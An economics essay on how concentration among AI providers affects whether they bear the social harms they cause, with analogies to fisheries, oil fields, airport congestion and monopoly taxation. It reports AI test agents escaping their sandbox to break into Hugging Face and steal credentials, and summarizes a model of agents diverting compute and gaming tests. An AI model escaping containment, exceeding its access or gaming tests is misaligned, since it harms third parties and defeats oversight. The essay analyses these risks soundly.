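# Market concentration among AI providers and the internalization of social harms

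## External harm, market structure and the AI industry today

AI providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and sell or release access to them, can harm people who neither build nor buy their products. A provider takes such harm into account only to the extent that it bears some of the cost, through lost customers, court judgments, regulation or damage to something it owns. These pressures may work quite differently in a market with two or three providers than in one with thirty. Economists have for decades studied how market concentration affects whether companies account for such harm in electricity, banking and other industries, and since about 2023 a few have studied it in AI.

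One example of external harm occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running security tests on AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long chains of actions on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had no part in the tests. Quartz (2026) reported that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, and that they compromised internal datasets and credentials.

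OpenAI did bear some of the consequences. It introduced stricter controls on its testing, some of which would slow its own research, TechCentral.ie reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that nobody at OpenAI had meant any harm, but asked for the full record of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. In late September, a nonprofit advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The group alleges that roughly 700 agents took part, stole credentials and uploaded malicious files, according to *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (ABC News, 2026). It wants the court to prevent a repeat, and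 OpenAI says the suit is without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face, the company the agents broke into, had not sued when it made its demands.

Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines an AI externality as an effect that a system has on others without their agreement and without compensation. Internalization means making the decision-maker bear that cost and therefore take it into account. It can leave some harm in place, since a system that creates a great deal of value may be worth running even if it displaces some jobs. Korinek and Balwit ask that someone weigh those job losses. Externalities can also be benefits, as when a research tool leads to discoveries worth far more to the world than to its developer.

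### Taxing the harm, or bargaining over it

The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that the state tax a harmful activity at a rate equal to the damage it does to others. Suppose a steelworks sells each ton at price p, pays a cost c to make it and does damage d to its neighbours in the process. Without a tax, it makes every ton for which p exceeds c. Society would want only the tons for which p exceeds c + d, and a tax of d would lead the steelworks to make only those. But the state has to know d to set the tax. With AI, the damage depends on what a model does and hardly at all on how much of it a provider sells, and one session in a billion may account for nearly all of it. A tax on sales would have raised nothing from the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was running a test and not selling anything. Taxing the risk instead would require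 an estimate of both the odds and the size of the damage. Insurers specialize in such estimates, but they are having difficulty with AI too. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in the prospectus for its share listing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. That warning concerns the size of the damage, and the odds are, if anything, harder to estimate.

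Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that a tax may be unnecessary. If everyone knows who holds the legal right (the factory to smoke, or the neighbours to clean air) and bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will agree to prevent the harm whenever preventing it costs less than suffering it, whichever side holds the right. Hugging Face is about as favourable a case for this as AI is likely to offer, because it involved one victim, one culprit, and two chief executives in contact with each other. But the bargaining started after the break-in, over a test that Hugging Face presumably knew nothing about beforehand. A bargain at that stage can transfer money and may make the next test more careful, but it cannot prevent the harm already done. The rights are also unsettled. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported Anthropic's admission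 that nobody yet knows when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it. And where the harm spreads thinly over millions of people, as with fraud or a decline in wages, the provider has no one to bargain with.

### Direct and social alignment

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals the system pursues. A system has direct alignment when its goals match those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals match the broader goals of society and take account of everybody it affects.

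Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with examples. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias. The program infers race from names and addresses, and the hiring comes out biased. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep users on a social network, learns that it is making politics more polarised, and carries on. The system does exactly what Mark wants, so the failure is social. In a variation of this example, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The code and the damage are the same, but the failure is now direct because Mark specified his goal too narrowly.

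Providers have a strong commercial reason to work on direct alignment, because a customer whose phone assistant calls the boss at 11 p.m. when asked for "Jon" (another of the paper's examples) will complain or switch. Customers don't put the same pressure on them to work on social alignment, though better direct alignment can also protect third parties. OpenAI presumably did not want its agents inside another company's servers, and it said afterwards that the incident pointed to a need for stronger alignment in its models, so better direct alignment would have spared Hugging Face as well. But it would not help the victims of a fraudster whose AI system follows instructions perfectly.

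An obvious objection to social alignment as a standard is that society does not have one set of goals. Korinek and Balwit concede this, citing Kenneth Arrow's 1950 result that, short of dictatorship, no general method can turn individual preferences into a complete and rational ranking for the group. They use a partial ranking instead. People disagree about a great deal, but nearly all agree that saving lives is better than not saving them, and a system counts as socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings on which there is general agreement. This weaker standard permits some harm from competition. When one company improves its AI and takes customers from another, the loser suffers a real external cost, but society generally approves of that sort of harm and does not want the winner to hold back because of it.

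### Who bears the harm

Whether concentration makes providers more careful depends mostly on who gets hurt, because harm to customers, rivals and everyone else affects a provider through different channels.

Customers have a contract and can stop paying. The provider can therefore lose revenue if its model gives a business bad advice, or if it withdraws access from companies that have built their products on the model, a risk that Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. How much it loses depends on whether the customer notices the harm and can switch to another provider.

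An AI company can also harm its rivals in ways other than taking their sales. Vipra and Korinek describe how, after Meta made the trained parameters of its Llama model available to outsiders, researchers used them to craft attacks that also bypassed the safety restrictions in ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Similarly, a bad accident at one lab can expose all of them to public distrust or new rules. The number of firms matters directly for this sort of harm, because a company that owned all four products would have been damaging itself.

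Harm to outsiders is hard to internalize. Outsiders include the people whom criminals defraud with a model's help, workers whose wages fall, and anyone whose systems a stray agent breaks into. They have no contract with the provider, and a monopolist has no more dealings with them than a small lab has. The provider bears the cost of harming them only if a court, a regulator or an angry public imposes it. Hugging Face is an unusual outsider because it is almost part of the industry. Vipra and Korinek listed it in 2023 among the leading language-model labs, with Google, Amazon and Nvidia among its investors. Its chief executive could put a price on the damage and get the press to report it, while most outsiders can do neither.

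### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one very large firm and many small ones scores far higher than a market with the same number of equal firms. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

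Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, surveyed business use of language models in mid-2025. Its shares work out as follows.

| Provider | Share of business use, % | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32 | 1,024 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 625 |
| Google | 20 | 400 |
| Meta | 9 | 81 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 13 | between 0 and 169 |
| Index | 100 | between 2,131 and 2,300 |

The remaining 13 percent adds 169 points to the index if one firm holds it, but almost nothing if it is split among dozens of small firms. A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the index by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab, so a merger of OpenAI and Google would have added 1,000 points on these figures.

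In a second survey, Andreessen Horowitz, another venture firm, asked 100 executives at large companies how they expected spending on models to be divided in 2026. They expected 53 percent to go to OpenAI and 18 percent each to Anthropic and Google, The Decoder reported. Those shares put the index between 3,457 and 3,578. Part of the difference between the two surveys comes from measuring spending rather than use. The firms' own investments may also play a part. Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, as TechBriefly (2025) noted, Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, and each firm's survey ranked its own investment first. Both surveys put the index well above 1,800.

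### The market in late 2026

Revenue figures for late 2026 put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which fits Menlo's survey much better than the forecast that Andreessen Horowitz collected. AI companies usually quote a run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Run rates make a fast-growing company look larger than its actual revenue does. Franzen gives Anthropic's actual revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI on course for about $70 billion. The latest figures that cover the whole market are from August, when You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic at $65 billion, OpenAI at over $40 billion and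 the entire generative AI market at close to $200 billion. On those figures, the two companies had a little over half the market and contributed roughly 1,450 points to the index, before counting any other company. These shares depend heavily on how the market is defined. Including applications built on top of the models makes the labs' shares smaller than they are in the sale of models alone.

Parekh calls the frontier "a two-horse race". The two labs' best public models tie on a capability index compiled by the research group Epoch AI and have the same list price. This description leaves out Google, which had 18 to 20 percent in both surveys. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter open-weight models. The best of these are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months, which is close enough to limit what a leader can charge for ordinary work.

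The AI labs are less separate than the index assumes, because investments and contracts tie them to the firms that supply their computing. Amazon and Alphabet both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), and Alphabet owns Google, which competes with Anthropic. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) lists a commitment of more than $100 billion between Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and a reported contract under which Anthropic rents computing from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a direct rival, for $1.25 billion a month. The chips come from an industry that Vipra and Korinek describe as also highly concentrated, with several bottlenecks along the supply chain.

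Vipra and Korinek attribute the small number of AI labs to the industry's cost structure. Training a frontier model costs a large fixed sum F, and answering each additional query costs a small amount c. The average cost over q queries is F/q + c, which falls as q grows, so the provider with the most users can undercut everyone else. Using one model for many trades, with only minor changes, saves more. In the extreme case, the result is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would be efficient on production cost alone, since a second would duplicate the training. The sums involved have grown enormously since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which cost over $100 million to train by the estimate they cite. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing, came to $900.9 billion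 in November 2026, about eleven times its annual run rate. Not all of that is strictly fixed cost, because much of the same hardware can serve customers and the need for it grows with use, but a newcomer would still have to raise money on something like that scale.

But no monopoly has emerged. When Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, OpenAI had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months. They judged the market close to Bertrand competition, in which as few as two sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until price falls to marginal cost. By Menlo's count, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 percent at the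 end of 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025. So an industry can be concentrated without its firms having market power, which is the ability to hold price above marginal cost or quality below the competitive level without losing most customers. The AI industry of 2026 appears to have very few firms, none of which is secure in its position.

### The trade-off as economists first put it for AI

Vipra and Korinek argued both for and against concentration. In its favour, they wrote that it may allow producers to "better internalize any potential safety risks", including accidents and malicious use, because competitive pressure might lead them to deploy products sooner and spend less on safety research. A small number of developers is also easier to monitor, and a monopolist tends to sell less at a higher price, which could even help if the product does harm.

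But they also feared that large providers would capture their regulators, and that an error or a poisoned dataset in one widely used model would spread to every business built on it. They qualified their own argument about racing, adding that a firm with monopoly profits and the power to corner the supply of chips and engineers might develop dangerous capabilities faster than many poorer firms could. They advised keeping the market open to new entrants and regulating the leaders somewhat like public utilities, which relies on government to ensure the care that neither concentration nor competition guarantees.

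The argument that concentration reduces social harm uses the word "internalize" too loosely. Vipra and Korinek reason that a provider under less competitive pressure has the time and money to be careful, and they accordingly hold that monopoly is better than breakneck competition if the monopolist is a "responsible" developer. An irresponsible one could spend the same time and money on something else. Strictly, a provider internalizes a harm only when it bears the cost, and size alone makes it do so only if a larger firm owns more of what is damaged.

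## How a larger firm comes to bear more of the harm it causes

An AI accident can damage the AI industry as a whole, and a larger provider owns more of that industry. If one provider's agents cause an outcry and governments respond by restricting all agents, a provider with half the market loses about twice as much as one with a quarter. This is the strongest argument that concentration makes providers careful. It applies even to a monopolist that cares only about profit, because the loss reduces its own profits.

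### The share rule

Suppose a risky decision does damage D to the industry's firms, split in proportion to market share, and damage H to everyone else. A firm with share s then loses s × D and bears none of H. If a precaution would prevent all the damage, the firm gains by paying for it only when it costs less than s × D, while society gains whenever it costs less than D + H.

In a simple example, total damage is 100, of which 80 (H) falls on outsiders and 20 (D) does not. Each of four equal firms counts only its share of D, 0.25 × 20 = 5, while a monopolist counts all 20. A safety test that costs 12 and prevents the damage is therefore worth running for the monopolist but not for any of the four firms. If the test costs 30, nobody runs it, although it would leave society 70 better off. Monopoly raises the share of the damage that a firm counts from 5 percent to 20 percent but no further,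 because even a monopolist doesn't count the 80 that falls on outsiders.

Under this rule, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index also measures how much of the harm to their own industry firms count, provided they cause harm in proportion to their size. A firm with share s then causes a fraction s of the harm and counts a fraction s of what it does to the industry, so the average fraction counted is the sum of the squared shares, which is the index divided by 10,000. In the two investor surveys of business customers, the index for AI is between about 2,100 and 3,600, so by this rule AI providers count 21 to 36 percent of the damage they do to their own industry. In the example, that is 4 to 7 out of 100.

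### Fisheries and oil fields

The argument for a single owner is most convincing where nearly all the damage falls inside the industry, as it does in fishing. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced overfishing to the sea's lack of economic rent, which is the amount by which the catch's value exceeds the cost of catching it. Anyone may fish, so boats keep joining until the average boat only just covers its costs.

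A fishery with invented numbers illustrates the share rule. Suppose that with E boats at sea, each boat's yearly catch is worth 20 − E once the fish stock has adjusted, and each boat costs 4 to run. One more boat lowers the value of every other boat's catch by 1, so it costs the rest of the fleet about E. With open access, boats join until 20 − E = 4, which leaves 16 boats and no surplus. A sole owner takes all the damage into account, stops at 8 boats and earns 64. Four equal firms, each taking a quarter of the damage into account, run about 13 boats in total and earn about 41. So if newcomers can't enter and all the damage falls on the fleet, four firms together earn nearly two thirds of what a sole owner would.

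The owner also has to care about the future. Anthony Scott showed in 1955 that a sole owner who looks only at the current season would fish just as hard as an open-access fleet (NAAFE, *Tribute to Anthony Scott*, 2005). Such an owner ignores the damage because it consists of a smaller stock the following year.

Newcomers can also undo restraint. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, points out that one fisher who holds back achieves nothing, because others can still enter. The paper quotes two US government biologists who wrote in 1919 that whatever an Alaskan salmon canner left to spawn, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans." Ownership of the fishing ground solves the problem, even if the owner has no monopoly in the fish market and competes with a hundred other grounds.

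From 2002 to 2004, regulators of the Chignik salmon fishery in Alaska split the permitted catch between a voluntary profit-sharing co-operative and boats that fished independently, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Deacon, Parker and Costello, in *Improving Efficiency by Assigning Harvest Rights to Fishery Cooperatives*, found that the co-operative left the fishing to its most efficient members and fished closer to port than the independents did. In *Reforming Fisheries* (2013), they estimated that this raised rents by at least 33 percent. Some independents lost out and sued, and the state's supreme court ruled that the co-operative broke a law requiring permit holders to operate their own boats. Members had chosen to join, so part of the difference may reflect who they were. *Turf Wars* reports an experiment that avoids this problem because the researchers divided the fishery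 themselves. Players in the divided fishery caught 20 percent more fish than players in an undivided one, and earned 37 percent less.

Oil fields have the same problem. Oil flows toward whichever well pumps hardest, and under US law it belongs to whoever brings it up. Rival leaseholders therefore pump fast, which wastes the pressure that drives oil to the surface and leaves some of it stuck in the rock. A single operator for the whole field would bear that loss in full, so leaseholders as a group gain from appointing one. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins, who studied these negotiations in the 1980s, found that leaseholders often failed to appoint one because they could not agree on what each lease was worth. As late as 1975, only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's came from fields under unified operation.

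Unified control clearly does a lot to reduce type D damage but nothing to reduce type H. A single operator of an oil field wastes less oil than rival leaseholders would, but has no more reason than they do to consider the climate damage from burning that oil.

### Airport delay

At an airport, as in AI, a few large firms and some small ones share a resource that none of them owns. Most US airports let planes use the runway in order of arrival, so an extra flight at a busy hour delays the others. Brueckner (2002), in *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power*, showed that in theory a monopoly airline takes into account all the congestion its flights cause, while each airline in an oligopoly considers only the congestion it imposes on itself, including its own passengers' lost time. In *Internalization of Airport Congestion* (2002), he explains that slower peak flights force an airline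 to cut its peak fares, so its passengers' lost time reduces its revenue.

When four airlines are the same size, each ignores the three quarters of the damage from an extra flight that falls on the others. A toll equal to the damage times 1 − s, where s is the airline's share of flights, would correct this, and large airlines would pay less per flight than small ones. Brueckner (2009), in *Airport Congestion Management*, applied the formula to Atlanta. Delta, with more than 70 percent of the flights, should pay about 30 percent of the damage from each extra flight, and AirTran, with around 10 percent, should pay 90 percent. He expected small airlines to oppose this fiercely.

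Economists have argued since the 1990s about whether airlines behave this way. Brueckner found that among the 25 most congested US airports, the more concentrated ones had fewer delays, other things equal, though he called this evidence rudimentary. Mayer and Sinai's *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays* used far more data, covering 66 million flights between 1988 and 2000. It compared each flight's travel time with the fastest on the same route that month. The average flight took about 30 minutes longer than the fastest, partly because of wind and weather. Raising an airport's concentration index by 20 percentage points cut travel time by 0.3 to 1.4 minutes, depending on whether the analysis controlled for fixed differences between airports. Flights leaving a hub, an airport where an airline's passengers change planes, took up to 7.2 minutes longer than flights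 from other airports, and the hub airline bore most of that delay. It accepted the delay because bunching its flights gives passengers more connections.

Joseph Daniel raised the main objection in 1995, in a study of Minneapolis–St. Paul. If the dominant airline cuts its peak flights, small airlines fill the gap, so it loses business without reducing congestion. It therefore has no reason to cut flights, however large its share. Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, tested 27 major US airports with detailed models of the queues for landing and takeoff, and largely rejected the idea that dominant airlines take into account the delay they cause themselves. Chicago O'Hare provided a cruder test. According to Molnar (2013), in *Congesting the commons*, regulators tried from 2004 onwards to get United and American to cut flights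 there voluntarily, but entrants undermined the cuts, and the Federal Aviation Administration brought back a cap on flights in August 2006.

The choice of delay measure also affects the answer. Rupp (2007), in *Do Carriers Internalize Congestion Costs?*, used about 505,000 flights from 1995 to 2004 and confirmed that trips at concentrated airports had less excess travel time, meaning time beyond the fastest possible trip. But flights there ran later against the timetable, and in the published version (2009) Rupp concluded that airlines do not internalize congestion. These figures can be read differently, because excess travel time is the slack an airline builds into its timetable plus the delay against that timetable. If the total is smaller at concentrated airports and the delay is larger, the slack must be smaller. Dominant airlines therefore seem to publish tighter timetables, which is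 bad for connecting passengers but does not mean that runways are more crowded.

Ater (2010), in *Internalization of Congestion at U.S. Hub Airports*, studied only busy periods, when an airline has most to gain from spacing out its flights. At 16 hubs in October 2000, busy periods dominated by one airline lasted longer and had flights spaced further apart. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with delays 0.4 minutes shorter for departures and 0.75 minutes shorter for arrivals. Because delays might also influence concentration, Ater used the airlines' control of airport gates to predict concentration.

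Molnar used changes in the weather to identify when an extra flight would cause the most congestion. He found that airlines avoided those times at the outlying airports in their networks but added flights at those times at their own hubs. He argues that they did this because a crowded runway keeps competitors out. A dominant firm with this motive treats damage to its rivals as a benefit, which the share rule leaves out.

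So even the favourable studies find effects of about a minute, and the size of the effect depends on how easily rivals can replace the activity a firm cuts. The share rule can account for this. If rivals replace a fraction f of the harm a firm avoids, the firm counts only s × (1 − f) × D. With f at one half, one of the four firms in the example counts 2.5 instead of 5, and with f at 1 it counts nothing. In AI, small labs and open-weight models are the equivalent of the small airlines. If a frontier lab withholds a capability that helps with hacking and an open-weight model offers it a few months later, the lab has delayed the backlash, perhaps usefully, but it still suffers the damage.

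### Shared owners

Competing firms can also take each other's losses into account when they have the same owners. If managers put a weight w on each dollar of their rivals' profits because their shareholders own the rivals too, a firm counts s + w(1 − s) of the industry's damage, where s is its own share. With w = 0.2, one of the four firms counts 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.40 of the 20, or 8, compared with 5 if the firms had no owners in common. Merging the four firms into two would raise the amount each counts to 10, so a fairly weak overlap of owners has more than half the effect of that merger.

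Robert Hansen and John Lott made the general case in 1996, in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*. They argued that diversified shareholders want each company to maximize the value of their whole portfolio rather than its own value, because some of its profit comes at the expense of their other holdings. This can lead a firm to count harms that a merger within its industry would not, because the portfolio includes companies outside the industry, such as a bank that refunds customers defrauded with a model's help. Suppose 30 of the 80 in outside damage falls on companies that the same investors own, and the AI firm gives those companies a weight of 0.2 as well. It then counts another 6, for a total of 14. A monopolist without such shareholders would count none of that 30.

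The best evidence that diversified owners act this way comes from carbon emissions. Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021), in *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world*, studied BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, which hold shares in nearly every listed company. These managers concentrated their private engagement on large, high-emitting companies in which they had a significant stake, and companies in which they held larger stakes later emitted less. The link grew stronger in the later years of the data, according to the working-paper version by Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues.

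That is still a correlation, and large listed companies were under pressure from governments and customers over the same years. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, two law professors, doubt that index funds have much incentive to intervene. A fund manager pays the full cost of pressing a company to change but keeps a tiny fraction of the gain, because it earns only a small fee on its clients' assets. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that even a fund eager to intervene would count only the climate damage that reaches its portfolio, which leaves out much of the damage in poor countries. His objection applies to AI as well, since a fund that owns bank shares would count the scam losses that banks refund but not the losses that victims bear themselves.

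A few large investors and suppliers connect AI providers. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without votes or a board seat, according to court filings that *The New York Times* reported in March 2025. Based on Menlo's shares of business use from that year, Google would count its own 20 percent of any industry-wide damage plus 14 percent of Anthropic's 32 percent, or about 24.5 percent in total. In the example, that raises the damage Google counts from 4 to 4.9. The stake gives Google a reason to avoid accidents that would hurt Anthropic, but Anthropic has no reason to count Google's losses unless Google can influence what it does.

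Microsoft comes closer to being a common owner. It emerged from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 with about 27 percent of the company, and a month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, alongside up to $10 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. But OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so Microsoft can only ask OpenAI to take care. Contracts create similar ties. If a public backlash shut down Anthropic's business, xAI could lose the reported $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays it for computing. These ties give a company a larger stake in the industry's health, but that company is often a supplier or minority investor with no say over how a lab tests its agents. They also weaken the incentive to compete on price.

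### Which AI harms fall on the industry

The share rule matters for AI only to the extent that AI accidents hurt AI companies in general. Some do. The attacks that researchers developed on Llama also worked on rival models, and a bad accident at one lab could lead to restrictions on all of them. Through such a backlash, the public makes the industry bear some of the harm done to outsiders.

A backlash depends on the public noticing the harm and knowing whom to blame. Newspapers report a break-in at a named company. But lower wages for translators have many causes, and a fraud victim may never learn that the caller's voice came from a model, or whose model it was. For harms like these, D may be close to zero, and then s makes no difference, whether it is 5 percent or 100. The share rule also doesn't apply when only the culprit is penalized. The early consequences of the Hugging Face break-in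 fell on OpenAI, which tightened its testing and faces a lawsuit. It would bear those consequences whether the market had three providers or thirty.

The opposite extreme is a disaster that destroys the value of every lab. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a model of this case published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016. Labs compete to build a transformative system, and a disaster reduces everyone's payoff to zero, as a total ban on the technology might. For each lab, the harm from a rival's victory is a fraction e of the harm from a disaster. When the labs know each other's capabilities, the leader accepts a probability of avoiding disaster equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, that probability is 20 percent. If the lab put a weight of 0.2 on its rivals' profits, e would be 0.8 and the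 probability would rise to 25 percent.

Bova and colleagues propose lowering e directly by having every lab pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. If the labs pledge half, and value the good causes that receive it as highly as their own profits, e falls from 1 to 0.5 and the leader accepts 40 percent. Sharing the prize through common owners or a pledge therefore helps, but with a narrow lead and these weights the labs still accept a disaster more often than not.

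The share rule becomes even less accurate for larger disasters, because an industry cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose all the AI labs together are worth 20. In a disaster that costs the world 100, a monopolist counts a fifth of the damage. In one that costs 10,000, it still counts only 20, or 0.2 percent, and four equal firms would count 5 each, or 0.05 percent. The people who run the labs could also lose their own lives and families, which may well influence them more than the company's value does, but it would influence them just as much in a market of thirty firms. Concentration therefore does the most to make firms count medium-sized harms, which are bad enough to hurt the whole industry but small enough that the industry's loss is a large part of the total.

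### When investors price a risk they cannot change

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models the case where every firm's share is close to zero. In the model, firms hand their computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to tasks nobody authorised, such as passing a test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the probability q of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. If a fraction ρ of output survives the loss, each firm expects to keep 1 − q + ρq of its profits. With q at 2 percent and ρ at one half, that is 99 percent.

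Investors in this model know about the danger and pay less for AI capacity because of it. But each investor is too small to affect q and takes it as given, so nobody gives up profit to reduce it. Similarly, investors who read about uninsurable catastrophes in Anthropic's prospectus may discount the shares by exactly the right amount without making a catastrophe any less likely.

Pinter finds a force that limits diversion even when nobody takes the common loss into account. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI and hire fewer people, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, and because the agents put some value on their firm's profits, they divert less than they otherwise would. A higher q weakens this effect because it makes useful work less rewarding without changing an agent's score on its unauthorised task. In the basic version of the model,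 everyone would gain if firms together cut their AI capacity slightly, or moved some of the money into checking what their agents do. With two industries, this result can reverse, and Pinter gives an example in which expanding AI in one of them reduces diversion overall.

To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger from the common loss. These figures are guesses by the kind of system whose behaviour is in question, so they deserve less weight than the reasoning about incentives.

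The share rule suggests that a larger owner would take more of the harm into account, since it would count its own effect on q. But even an owner of every firm would not count the whole loss. Workers and owners in Pinter's model lose the same fraction of their incomes, so if wages make up 60 percent of output, workers bear 60 percent of the loss, which the owner has no financial reason to consider.

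Pinter also considers a single AI controller that directs the agents of many firms, which resembles a market where most companies run on one provider's model. Such a controller has a reason to limit diversion, because it takes into account that diversion exposes all its firms to the common loss. But it is also large enough to affect wages, and diversion holds down the wages its firms pay, which gives it a reason to divert more. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore reduce or increase diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

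## How market power changes the amount of harmful output

A firm with market power sells less than a competitive industry would in order to keep its price up. If each unit sold harms outsiders, the firm may therefore do less harm than a competitive industry, even if it ignores that harm completely. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that if a monopolist already sells too little, a tax equal to the full damage makes it sell even less and can leave society worse off than no tax at all.

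### How much each kind of market sells

Suppose customers buy Q units when the price is P = 10 − Q, and each unit costs 2 to make and does damage d to outsiders. Firms under perfect competition drive the price down to 2 and sell 8 units. A monopolist has to cut its price on every unit to sell one more, so an extra unit adds only 10 − 2Q to its revenue. It stops when that equals its cost of 2, at 4 units and a price of 6. Two Cournot firms, which each choose their output taking the other's as given, sell about 5.33 units between them.

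A unit is worth making if a customer values it at more than 2 + d, so the best output is 8 − d. Total welfare is the units' value to customers minus the cost of making them and the damage they do, or (8 − d)Q − Q²/2.

| Market | Output | Price | Welfare, d = 1 | Welfare, d = 3 | Welfare, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 4 | 6 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Two Cournot firms | 5.33 | 4.67 | 23.1 | 12.4 | 1.8 |
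| Perfect competition | 8 | 2 | 24 | 8 | −8 |
| Best possible | 8 − d | 2 + d | 24.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 |

When the damage is 1, the best output is 7, and competition comes closest to it. When the damage is 2, monopoly and competition do equally well. When the damage is 3, the best output is 5, and two firms come closest to it. Once the damage exceeds 4, even a monopolist sells too much, though less than competing firms would.

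Cournot firms produce exactly the best output when there are 8/d − 1 of them, which is seven firms if the damage d is 1, three if it is 2 and one if it is 4. A regulator therefore can't tell how many firms would be best without knowing d, and nobody has a good estimate of d for AI. The monopolist would also sell the same 4 units if the product were harmless, so it isn't limiting output because of the damage.

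### Taxing a monopolist

Under competition, a tax of 3 per unit, equal to the damage, brings output to the best quantity. Output falls from 8 to 5, and welfare, counting the tax revenue, rises from 8 to 12.5. The same tax cuts the monopolist's output from 4 to 2.5, and welfare falls from 12 to about 9.4. To get the monopolist to sell the best quantity, the state would have to subsidize each unit by 2, even though the product is harmful.

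A. H. Barnett gave a general formula for the best tax on a polluting monopolist in *The Pigouvian Tax Rule Under Monopoly* (1980). In simple notation, it is

t = d − m × r

Here d is the damage from one more unit of pollution, m is the gap between the monopolist's price and its marginal cost, including the tax, and r is how much output society loses for each unit of pollution that the tax removes. Each lost unit of output was worth m more to a customer than it cost the firm, so society loses m × r in value for each unit of pollution removed. In the example, the firm can pollute less only by selling less, so r is 1. At the best output m is 5, which gives t = 3 − 5 = −2, the subsidy above.

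If the firm can fit a filter, r, the output lost per unit of pollution removed, is much smaller. With damage of 3, a gap of 4 and an r of 0.1, the best tax is 2.6, close to the full damage. The monopolist would still sell too little, because correcting both pollution and low output would take a tax on pollution and a separate subsidy for output.

Buchanan thought the full tax was right only in "situations of competition". Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann disagreed in 1984, arguing that in practice the benefits of less pollution would far outweigh the losses from market power. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, reached a conclusion closer to Buchanan's. In their model, monopoly and pollution limits both raise prices, which reduces what wages can buy and discourages work. Limiting pollution therefore brings a smaller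 gain under monopoly than under competition.

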